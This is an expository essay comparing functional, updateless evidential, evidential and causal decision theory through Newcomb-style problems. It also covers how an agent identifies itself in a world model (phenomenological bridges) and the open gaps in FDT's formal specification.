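# Functional decision theory, updateless evidential decision theory, and updating on one's own existence

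## What do evidential, updateless and functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program. It assigns probabilities to states of the world, based on how likely it thinks they are, and utilities to outcomes, based on how much it wants them. The usual advice is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

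Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT) are two fairly recent accounts of how an agent should choose. They recommend the same choice in most of the standard test problems, so it is unclear whether they are two theories or one theory in two notations. Both grew out of an older dispute over how to calculate expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that gives the highest expected value conditional on its observations and on doing that act, so its own act counts as evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The two calculations agree for most everyday choices, since an act is normally evidence of a good outcome only because it helps cause that outcome. They give different answers in what Sjölander (2026), in *A causal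 modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls "exotic" problems. These typically involve someone who can predict the agent's acts, and decades of debate about them have produced no consensus.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

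Dollars here stand for utility. An agent that follows EDT treats one-boxing as strong evidence that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It treats two-boxing as strong evidence that the box is empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. An agent that follows CDT starts with some probability *p* that the box is full, which neither act can change. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. This agent therefore takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

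Evidential theorists point out that one-boxers end up with the million. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, which proves nothing about rationality. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced agreement. He favors two-boxing with any predictor that could be built today, which would rely on statistical patterns in how people choose. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If simulated thinking is conscious, the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. Even CDT then favors taking one box, because the agent's choice may be what causes the predictor to fill it.

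### Why an agent might decline to update

In the original problem, the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. In Transparent Newcomb, Gary Drescher's 2006 variant, it can see inside both boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains that the italicised condition keeps the problem coherent. If the predictor had to forecast what the agent will actually do, an agent could resolve to take one box exactly when the million is missing, and every prediction about that agent would be false.

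Suppose the agent sees the million. Its *prior* is the probabilities it uses before taking any observation into account. *Updating* means moving from the prior to probabilities conditional on what it has observed. An agent that updates is now certain that the box is full, so its choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both.

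But agents who reason this way hardly ever see a million dollars. We can work out how much money this loses them by comparing policies, where a *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies. If the predictor is 99% accurate, their expected winnings, calculated from the prior, are as follows.

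| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | take both | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

EDT and CDT agents take both boxes whatever they see. The predictor foresees this 99% of the time, and they get $1,000. It errs the other 1% of the time, and they get $1,001,000, so they average $11,000. An agent committed to leaving the $1,000 behind when the other box is full gets the million 99% of the time. When the predictor errs, the agent finds that box empty and takes the $1,000, so it averages $990,010.

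Either kind of updating agent would therefore bind itself in advance if it could. MacDermott and colleagues observe that binding is unnecessary, because an agent that acts as it would have wished to bind itself does equally well. To do this, the agent must be updateless, meaning that it evaluates its choices by the prior, without conditioning on what it has seen.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an EDT agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because if it couldn't see into the second box, its choice would again be evidence about the contents. It is odd for a theory of rationality to make an agent pay to know less. They also compare Transparent Newcomb with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a traveler dying in the desert only if she predicts that the traveler will pay her $1,000 once they reach town. The two problems have the same structure,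 yet many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that one-boxers end up richer but still calls their choice irrational, because an agent who sees two full boxes is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. The figures in the table cannot settle this dispute. They show which policy is more profitable when judged before the agent sees the boxes, and the dispute is over whether an agent who has already seen them should still judge from that standpoint.

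### From EDT to UEDT

In symbols, a follower of EDT chooses the act that maximizes

E[*V* | observation, act].

*V* is the value, or utility, of whatever outcome results. E stands for expectation, the average of *V* over all the ways things might turn out, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The vertical bar reads "given". To its right stand the things the agent takes as true while it computes the average: everything it has observed, and the supposition that it does the act under consideration. The agent works out this number for each available act and does the one that scores highest. (An act to which it assigns probability zero gets no score, since there is nothing to condition on.)

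A follower of UEDT chooses the policy that maximizes

E[*V* | policy].

Here the agent supposes only that it has a certain policy, and uses its prior to judge how good that news would be. In Transparent Newcomb, the news that it has the policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full is very good, because agents with that policy mostly find the box full. The agent picks the best policy and takes the act which that policy assigns to its actual observation.

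The second formula scores policies instead of single acts and no longer conditions on the agent's observation, and both changes are needed. An agent that scored policies but still conditioned on seeing the full box would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. An agent that dropped the observation but still scored single acts can also go wrong, as in an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this work first appeared. An experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that scores one act at a time may suspect that its counterpart will say $10, and say $10 in order to match. An agent that scores whole policies will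 find that saying $20 either way is best.

An agent that doesn't update can still use evidence, because its policy can assign different acts to different observations, and a good policy usually will. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, which is also what an agent that updated after every draw would say. Skipping the update changes the advice only when what the agent would do after one observation affects how well it does in a case where it observes something else, or affects whether it makes that observation at all.

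### FDT and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The other ingredient of FDT concerns copies, and Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it with the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and its exact psychological twin sit in separate rooms, with no signal passing between them, and each must cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way and know it. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

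A follower of CDT defects because the twin's choice is causally independent of its own, and defecting pays $1,000 more whichever choice the twin makes. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000. A follower of EDT cooperates because cooperating would be excellent evidence that the twin is cooperating too.

A follower of FDT also cooperates, but for a different reason. It regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed procedure that takes in beliefs and goals and returns a choice. The twin computes the same function, so both would cooperate if it returned "cooperate" and both would defect if it returned "defect". The agent prefers the first outcome. In general, under FDT, an agent should choose the output of its decision function that would be best if every process depending on that function changed with it.

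Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. A process subjunctively depends on a function when the process would have gone differently had the function's output been different. They compare it to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but it would be foolish to imagine one correctly showing 7336 while the other, also working properly, shows something else. An agent and its twin are related in the same way as the two calculators. So, more loosely, are an agent and Newcomb's predictor, whose forecast comes from an accurate model of the agent's decision function. When the agent imagines its function returning "two boxes", it must also imagine the predictor forecasting two boxes, so it takes one. A serious open problem for the theory is what it means to suppose that a function returns something it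 does not in fact return.

FDT gives the updateless answer in Transparent Newcomb. Even when the agent can see the million, it considers what its function should return on the input "both boxes full". If the function returned "take both", the predictor would probably have known this and left the million out of the box. So the agent takes only the million and leaves the $1,000.

MacDermott and colleagues compare these theories and include an updateless form of CDT, under which the agent picks the policy with the best causal effects according to its prior.

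| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| UEDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Agents that follow updateless CDT do well against predictors, because their policy is already in place when the predictor examines it and so is a cause of the prediction. They still defect against a twin, because their policy does not cause the twin's. A theory can therefore skip the update or take account of copies without doing both.

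### Where the theories came from

Updateless decision theory began with a post by Dai in August 2009, although the name came later. Dai wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published the details of a similar idea. Dai's agent is a program that chooses its output for a given input by working out what follows from that choice in every world it cares about, and it never explicitly updates. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) represents the decision-maker as an abstract computation within a causal diagram, but its agent still updates. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) treated choosing policies and reasoning about logical counterfactuals (claims about what would hold if a function had an output that it does not in fact have) as two distinct advances. Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) introduced the name FDT and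 presented the theory as a generalization of Dai's and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Dai's formulation was closer to EDT and Yudkowsky's to CDT, and the LessWrong entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse the causal-graph style of reasoning in FDT.

### What is left to separate them

UEDT and FDT give the same verdict in all three problems, but by different reasoning. A follower of UEDT treats its policy as evidence, while a follower of FDT imagines its decision function returning something else and traces what would change. MacDermott and colleagues find so little practical consequence in this difference that they call UEDT "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". They expect the two to diverge only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined. If both theories skip the update and take account of copies and predictors, the only difference left may be how they treat the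 fact that the agent exists.

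## Why does evidential decision theory have to find the agent in the world?

EDT conditions on what the agent has observed, so it rules out any possible world in which nobody makes those observations. Checking this takes no effort in Newcomb's problem, which specifies who the agent is. It is harder when the agent's hypotheses describe whole physical worlds, each as a list of particles and the laws that move them, because nothing in the list identifies the agent.

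*Naturalized induction* is the task of assigning probabilities to descriptions of a physical world that includes the reasoner. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Naturalized induction* that EDT and CDT both need a solution to this task and that neither has one. Oesterheld exempts logical decision theories such as FDT, in which the agent chooses the output of an algorithm rather than a single physical act.

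### Five possible worlds

Oesterheld's example has five world models, each with a prior probability of 1/5. They could be cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. The agent makes an observation, *o*. Worlds 1 and 2 contain no agents at all, and world 3 contains no agent that observes *o*. Worlds 4 and 5 each contain exactly one agent that does. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each world after the observation:

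P(world | *o*) = P(*o* | world) × P(world) / P(*o*).

P(*o* | world) is 0 for worlds 1, 2 and 3, so their probability falls to zero. It is 1 for worlds 4 and 5. P(*o*) is therefore 2/5, and worlds 4 and 5 each end up with a probability of (1/5) / (2/5) = 1/2.

The agent must now choose between two acts. In world 4, the agent that observes *o* does the first act, and in world 5 it does the second. Doing the first act would therefore make the agent certain that it lives in world 4. If world 4 is the better world, EDT recommends the first act, by the same reasoning as in Newcomb's problem.

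The arithmetic is easy because the example stipulates which worlds contain an agent observing *o*. Given only the five grids, someone would have to decide which patterns of cells were agents and what those agents were observing.

### From atoms to observations

Oesterheld attributes the difficulty to a type mismatch. An observation is something like a number or a string of text, while a world model describes atoms or cells. We cannot check whether the string "red" appears in a list of particle positions, because the list contains no strings. The agent therefore needs a rule for identifying which physical processes in a described world count as the agent having its observations. Rob Bensinger, who wrote a series of posts on the problem, calls such a rule a *phenomenological bridge*.

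*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) illustrates the idea with Cai, an imaginary agent in a cellular automaton. Cai experiences a sequence of colors, but the tiles of its world are only black, white or gray. Cai might suppose that it is the black tile in the middle of the grid and that the colors it sees depend on the states of the neighboring tiles. This supposition is a bridge, which Cai has to add to the laws of the grid because they do not imply it.

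Adding a bridge to real physics makes a hypothesis much more complex. In an interview, Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy points out that physicists prefer simple theories, but that their theories describe quantum fields and not what a camera will record when it turns two degrees to the right. The laws of physics are a usable hypothesis only when combined with a translation from one to the other. That translation is extremely complex, so a reasoner that favors simple hypotheses will count it against the combined hypothesis, even if the laws themselves are simple.

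An agent doesn't have to find itself in the world if it never describes the world from outside. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, works this way. Its hypotheses predict its next input from its past inputs and actions, and those inputs arrive already labeled as its own. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

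Bensinger objects that such an agent can only form hypotheses about which inputs will come next, so it cannot consider that an anvil will fall on its hardware and end its experience. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, and every pixel goes black. The agent may then take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black, because this adds very little complexity to a hypothesis about pixels, though it would be an absurdly contrived law about particles. Kosoy adds that such an agent cannot make sense of events before it existed, so it has no use for the theory of evolution.

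Wyeth and Hutter study a modest repair, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its inputs. The resulting agent, "joint AIXI", follows a form of EDT, because each action it takes raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted that action. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI's predictions can fail even when the environment just repeats each action back as the next input. They leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. A version whose probabilities sum to one does learn any deterministic environment. The hypotheses still concern sequences of labeled actions and inputs, so an agent cannot use this repair to find where it is among the atoms.

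In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger asks whether an agent that knew enough could do without bridges, and argues that learning requires new data, beliefs for the data to change and a link between the two. Without the link, Cai would keep collecting colors and never change its mind about the grid.

### Is there a fact about which process is the agent?

Oesterheld grants that a world made only of rocks contains no agents. But it is hard to state a rule that covers every case, and Oesterheld suspects that no rule could be correct, because claims of the form "this physical process implements that algorithm" may not be objectively true or false, and there seems to be no way to test them.

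Philosophers of mind have long had this worry. If a rock warms through a thousand distinguishable temperatures during a morning, and a program takes a thousand steps to run, we can write a table that pairs the first temperature with the first step, the second with the second, and so on. According to this table, the rock has run the program. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, accepts that almost any system implements any computation if we allow every such mapping. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices that philosophers typically regard as arbitrary: where to draw the boundary of the system, which of its inputs and outputs to attend to, and what its states mean.

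Mallah responds by restricting the mappings, requiring the parts of a system's state to be suitably independent of one another. Mallah also defends the more familiar requirement that the system *would* have gone through the right steps from other starting states. The table for the rock does not specify what the rock would have done if the program had received a different input. Restrictions like these plausibly exclude the rock, but a decision theory also has to classify processes that closely resemble the agent, such as a rough simulation of it or a program that reaches the same decisions by another method.

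Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, suggests weighing the possible interpretations of a system by their simplicity, their reliability and how well they hold up in counterfactual cases, so a process could count as the agent to some degree. Kosoy and Alexander Appel take a more direct approach. Their agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives in those places. If the code is not running anywhere, Kosoy says, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. This is a precise form of what EDT needs, but it works only if there is a satisfactory mathematical account of when a universe runs a piece of code.

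Oesterheld also considers a pragmatic criterion, on which a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. But two processes can agree in every output and have little else in common. Insertion sort puts the items of a list into place one at a time, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and joins them, yet both return the same answer for every list. If programs had experiences, these two would have different ones. This matters because a bridge is supposed to identify whose *observations* are whose. A degree of implementation would also have to be a single number, and one number generally cannot capture the relation between two uncertain quantities.

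A commenter on the post argued that if Oesterheld's doubt is right, no decision theory can be objectively correct either, because whether any agents exist would not be an objective matter. Oesterheld accepted some of this and suggested that decision theories might be like priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which also have no further justification. The commenter replied that a starting point can be true even if we can't justify it. An agent that has to act still needs some bridge, whether or not any facts make one bridge correct.

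### Counting observers is a separate question

Suppose one world contains ten agents that observe *o* and another contains only one. It is controversial whether this makes the first world more probable. This question belongs to *anthropics*, the study of what we can infer from our own existence and position. It arises only after a bridge has determined how many agents in each world observe *o*.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that shows how the two questions differ. The predictor is right only 75% of the time because it tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. If the coin lands tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box. As in Neal's argument, a follower of CDT must ask whether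 it is the simulation. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is not.

Cooper and colleagues describe two ways of assigning the probabilities. On the "halfing" view, the agent would face the boxes whichever way the coin landed, so it learns nothing about the coin and tails keeps probability 1/2. The agent then has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. On the "thirding" view, the agent counts the expected number of its copies in each position. The three positions are equally likely, so the chance of being the simulation is 1/3. We can calculate from these probabilities that taking one box is better by $249,250 for a halfer and by about $332,667 for a thirder.

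So CDT recommends one box under either counting rule. But the choice of bridge reverses the advice in this problem. If the simulation does not count as the agent, the agent is certainly the real one, and CDT recommends both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues go further and suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation. Whether something counts as the agent might depend only on what it does, and an accurate prediction always matches what the agent does. Neal counts only a simulation of the agent's thoughts as the agent.

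### One Button Per Agent

Oesterheld constructs two problems to show how much can depend on a bridge. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function each live in a room with a button. Agent 1 creates 1 unit of utility if she presses her button, while agent 2 creates −50 if she presses hers. You know that agent 1 is an *instance* of you, meaning a physical process that carries out your algorithm. Should you press your button?

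If agent 2 is also an instance of you, you cannot tell which agent you are. If you give each possibility equal credence, pressing has an expected causal effect of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5, so under CDT you should not press. If agent 2 is not an instance of you, you must be agent 1. Pressing can then cause only the gain of 1, so under CDT you should press.

EDT advises against pressing in both cases. Both agents exist, and they are so similar that if you press, agent 2 almost certainly presses too. You should therefore expect a total of about 1 − 50 = −49 if you press and about zero if you don't. It makes no difference whether agent 2 is *you*, as long as her act is correlated with yours. The correlation can be weak, since with these payoffs EDT advises against pressing whenever your pressing raises the probability that she presses by more than two percentage points.

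Oesterheld observes that this is essentially Newcomb's problem with a predictor that may be simulating you, and that pressing corresponds to taking both boxes.

### One Button Per World

In the other problem, the two agents are in different worlds, and exactly one of the worlds is real. Each world contains one agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are again similar and share a utility function. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of utility in world 1 and −50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. Oesterheld gives no prior probabilities, so let the two worlds be equally likely.

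Suppose the agent in world 2 is also an instance of you. Your observations fit both worlds, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. Your choice does not help you tell them apart, since you would do the same thing in either. Pressing the button has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5 and not pressing has a value of zero, so under EDT you should not press.

Now suppose the agent in world 2 is not an instance of you. Then nobody in world 2 is having your observations. Since you are having them, world 2 is not real, and its probability falls to zero, as it did for worlds 1, 2 and 3 in the earlier example. Pressing is worth 1, so pressing is the right choice under EDT.

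When a commenter asked whether "not real" meant only that you are somewhere else, while world 2 still exists, Oesterheld replied that world 2 would not exist at all. This is why correlation no longer protects a follower of EDT. In One Button Per Agent, the other agent's button can do harm whoever she is, and your choice is evidence about whether she will press it. In One Button Per World, you have already concluded there is no other agent, so it does not matter how closely her choice would have matched yours.

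The table gives the value of pressing compared with not pressing, assuming that the two agents always act alike and that an agent unsure which instance it is gives each possibility equal weight.

| Problem | Theory | The other agent is an instance of you | The other agent is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per Agent | EDT | −49 | −49 |
| One Button Per World | CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
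| One Button Per World | EDT | −24.5 | +1 |

Each world in One Button Per World contains only one candidate for being you, so halfers and thirders agree about the probabilities, and the difference between −24.5 and +1 comes entirely from the bridge.

A defender of EDT could reply that if you know nobody in world 2 could be you, you have learned that the dangerous button doesn't exist, and it would be foolish not to press the harmless one. This reply works if there is a fact about who counts as you. But Oesterheld suggests there may be no such fact, in which case EDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice about how to interpret a physical process.

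You could treat the bridge as uncertain by giving probability *c* to the claim that the agent in world 2 is an instance of you. The value of pressing is then (1 − 50*c*) / (1 + *c*), which is positive only if *c* is below 2%, so even a low probability can stop you from pressing. But it is unclear what evidence could raise or lower *c*, because you would see the same room and button whether or not the claim was true. If there is no fact of the matter, it is also unclear what *c* would be a probability of.

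### Why CDT is at least as exposed

CDT also starts with the probabilities of worlds given the agent's observations, and differs from EDT only in how it evaluates acts. A bad bridge can therefore make a follower of either theory rule out the wrong worlds, and the two theories give the same pair of answers in One Button Per World.

CDT also needs a bridge because its followers ignore what their acts indicate about a twin or a simulation. They therefore see another process's behavior as something they might control only if they think they might *be* that process. Oesterheld concludes that CDT works only with phenomenological bridges and expects them to be much harder to remove from CDT than from EDT.

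### Does UEDT inherit the problem?

A UEDT agent does not condition on its observations, so it never has to rule out a world because nobody in that world has made those observations. Updateless decision theory was the only framework Bensinger knew of that might do without bridges, because it has no hypotheses for the agent to update. Bensinger did not claim to understand the theory well enough to say whether it succeeds. A commenter on Oesterheld's post thought that the original updateless decision theory already dealt with naturalized induction in this way.

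But UEDT evaluates *the agent's* policy, and that phrase must refer to something too. Suppose you are considering the policy of pressing the button whenever you see one. To judge how good this news would be, you need to know how likely the agent in world 2 is to press her button, given that policy. If the policy belongs to a particular physical agent, you need the same bridge as before to say which processes in world 2 are that agent and which events count as its seeing a button. You might instead treat the policy as a fact about an abstract program, and ask only how closely each physical process is correlated with it. You would then not have to decide which processes are you, but you would still need probabilities that connect the program's output to the movements of atoms, and it is not obvious where those would come from without a bridge.

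## How much of functional decision theory has been specified?

FDT treats a choice as the output of an abstract function, so it needs an account of how physical events depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula that works when given a graph of everything that depends on the function, but they do not know how to find that graph in general.

Under EDT, CDT and FDT, the agent imagines doing each available act, estimates how good the resulting world would be and does the act that scores highest. The theories differ on how to imagine an act. Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we *learn* that it took the $1, we should suspect that it had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. If we instead ask what would have happened *had* it taken the $1, the answer is that it would be $99 poorer. EDT uses the first kind of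 reasoning. CDT and FDT use the second, but they differ on what else would have been different.

For CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares use the methods of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a probability distribution *P* and a graph *G*, whose arrows run from causes to effects. An operation called *do* sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. After observing *x*, a follower of CDT chooses the act that maximizes

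E[*V* | do(act), *x*].

In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the contents of the box, so "do(one box)" does not change the probability that the box is full.

### The "true" operator

For FDT, *P* has to cover mathematics as well. It might include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336, and it must include a variable for the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent then needs a counterpart of *do* for mathematical statements. Yudkowsky and Soares call it *true*. It takes a statement and gives the probabilities that would hold if the statement were true, even if it is in fact false. One could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. FDT would then recommend the act that maximizes

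E[*V* | true(my decision function returns this act)].

Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is unclear how to define the *true* operator, and they do without it. It is hard to define because, if the agent's function returns "one box", there is no possible world in which it returns "two boxes" on the same input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Supposing otherwise leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the box is full and that it is empty. Ordinary probability theory cannot condition on a contradiction, because contradictions have a probability of zero. A usable *true* would have to change the function's output and the predictor's forecast while leaving the rest of arithmetic and the laws of physics unchanged.

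Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such logical counterfactuals, which philosophers call counterpossibles.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent ask, "What if I used a *different* decision function?" and find that this doesn't avoid the difficulty. Supposing that an agent runs another program involves no contradiction, but Newcomb's predictor has modeled the function that the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine the predictor forecasting as if *that* function behaved like the alternative, which is the same impossible supposition as before.

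They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and ordinary people can often tell when someone is predicting them and take this into account. But the mathematicians usually do not know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent may already have worked out that it will take one box and must still be able to say what would follow if it took two.

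### Equation (4)

The paper's solution is to give the agent the answers in advance. The graph *G* now shows how mathematical facts bear on each other and on physical events, as well as what causes what. Pearl's *do* can then take over the job of *true*. This gives equation (4), the paper's official statement of FDT:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E[*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*)].

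Newcomb's problem has no observation to include, and arrows run from the variable in quotation marks to both the agent's act and the prediction. Setting the variable therefore changes the probability that the box is full. The agent calculates the same two figures as a follower of EDT and takes one box.

FDT appears on both sides of the equation, which looks circular. On the left, it stands for the act that the calculation produces. The expression in quotation marks (the paper uses underlining) is only the *name* of a variable in the agent's model, and it means "whatever this calculation returns". The agent can use the name without knowing the value, just as you can write "the answer to this sum" before working it out. The name also includes a full description of the model, which in turn includes the name. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that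 contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers use the same technique, called quining, to write programs that print their own source code.

The *do* operation overrides whatever the agent believed about the variable, so the formula still works when the agent is nearly certain of its own choice. Suppose it is sure that it will take one box, and therefore 99% sure that the box is full. To evaluate taking both, it sets the variable to "two boxes" and imagines a world where that box is probably empty, so its confidence that the box is full gives it no reason to take both.

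### How an observation enters

The formula for CDT conditions on the observation *x*, whereas equation (4) uses *x* only to name the variable that the agent sets. An FDT agent that observes something new therefore sets a different variable but does not update its probabilities.

In Transparent Newcomb, the graph has one variable for what the function returns on seeing a full box and another for what it returns on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends on the "full" variable. It also determines what the agent sees, and so which of the two variables controls its act. Suppose the agent sees the million, and let *q* be its probability that it would take both boxes if the second were empty. It now sets the "full" variable to each value in turn:

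- If the output is "leave the $1,000", the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability 0.99. Otherwise it finds the box empty and gets an average of *q* × $1,000. The total is $990,000 + *q* × $10.
- If the output is "take both", the agent gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01. Otherwise it again gets an average of *q* × $1,000. The total is $10,010 + *q* × $990.

The agent leaves the $1,000, whatever *q* is.

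However, when Yudkowsky and Soares write out the expression for this problem, they add "OBS = full" to the right of the bar. Read literally, this means that the agent holds fixed that the box is full, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. The added term is almost certainly a mistake, because Equation (4) has no such term, the calculation doesn't use it, and the surrounding text says that the agent does not condition on what it sees. But elsewhere the paper says that an agent's model of the world might be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far", so a reader could reasonably wonder whether *P* has already been updated on *x*.

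*P* must be a prior for FDT to give the verdicts Yudkowsky and Soares want. Equation (4) does not specify how much information this prior may include, or whether it may include the fact that the agent exists.

### Where would the graph come from?

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories by asking what evidence an agent would need to use them. An EDT agent could watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, what they did and how well they fared. A CDT agent could run an experiment that randomly assigned acts to similar agents, provided that no predictor could foresee the assignments. An FDT agent would have to change a function's output in every copy and simulation at once. We can often imagine the result, but nobody can run the experiment, and we have no theory of what other evidence could replace it. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we cannot yet say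 how FDT agents could learn what they need to know, "even in principle".

Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem of inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. They draw the graphs in their examples by hand, which is harmless when a twin is an exact copy but takes more judgment when a predictor is imperfect. Their graph for Newcomb's problem treats the predictor's 1% error rate as a separate random event, so the forecast would match the function's output 99% of the time whichever output we imagine. A good record of predicting what agents actually did is not enough to establish that the forecast would match in both cases.

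Footnote 9 of the paper mentions a way to avoid the graph. Some supporters of FDT hope to learn how to condition on mathematical facts directly. The agent would then choose the act that maximizes

E[*V* | my decision function returns this act],

which the footnote calls an evidential version of FDT. It needs conditional probabilities that still make sense when the condition is a false mathematical statement, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no formal definition of these. They therefore present the graph as a stand-in and do not insist that FDT must use interventions.

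### One act or a whole policy?

Equation (4) sets the output for a single observation. A 2025 objection is that FDT therefore updates, and that it fails in games where twins play different roles. One such game is a twin prisoner's dilemma in which a coin toss after the copying makes one twin the guard and the other the inmate, and each twin learns its own role. The payoffs are the same as before, except that the guard gets an extra dollar in every outcome.

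The twins now have different observations, so they set different variables. When the guard sets the output for guards, the output for inmates does not change. The guard therefore earns $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and get about $1,000 each. Both would have received about $1,000,000 by cooperating, so an agent that could commit before the coin toss would commit to cooperating in either role.

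The objection assumes for the sake of argument that FDT evaluates outcomes from the prior. But the reasoning above counts only the guard's payoff, so it uses the information that the agent is the guard. Under the prior, the agent is equally likely to be the inmate, facing a twin whose act depends on the variable being set. If the output for guards is "cooperate", the guard loses $1,000 and the inmate gains $1,000,000. The agent's expected gain is therefore ($1,000,000 − $1,000) / 2 = $499,500, and equation (4) recommends cooperating. The game shows what would go wrong if FDT updated on the agent's role, but not that FDT does so.

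Choosing one act at a time can still lead to a bad result, as it did with the experimenter who offers $10 or $20 and pays only for matching answers. An agent that sees heads can choose its output for heads, but it has to guess its output for tails. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to say $10 on tails, then under equation (4) it should say $10 on heads too.

Yudkowsky and Soares address this case in footnote 7, where they say that in their preferred version of FDT the agent chooses among policies, and that this makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents. We can picture the policy as a single variable that determines the output for every observation. The agent sets that variable and then does whatever the policy assigns to its actual observation. Another reader made this point in reply to the 2025 objection, and the objector accepted it.

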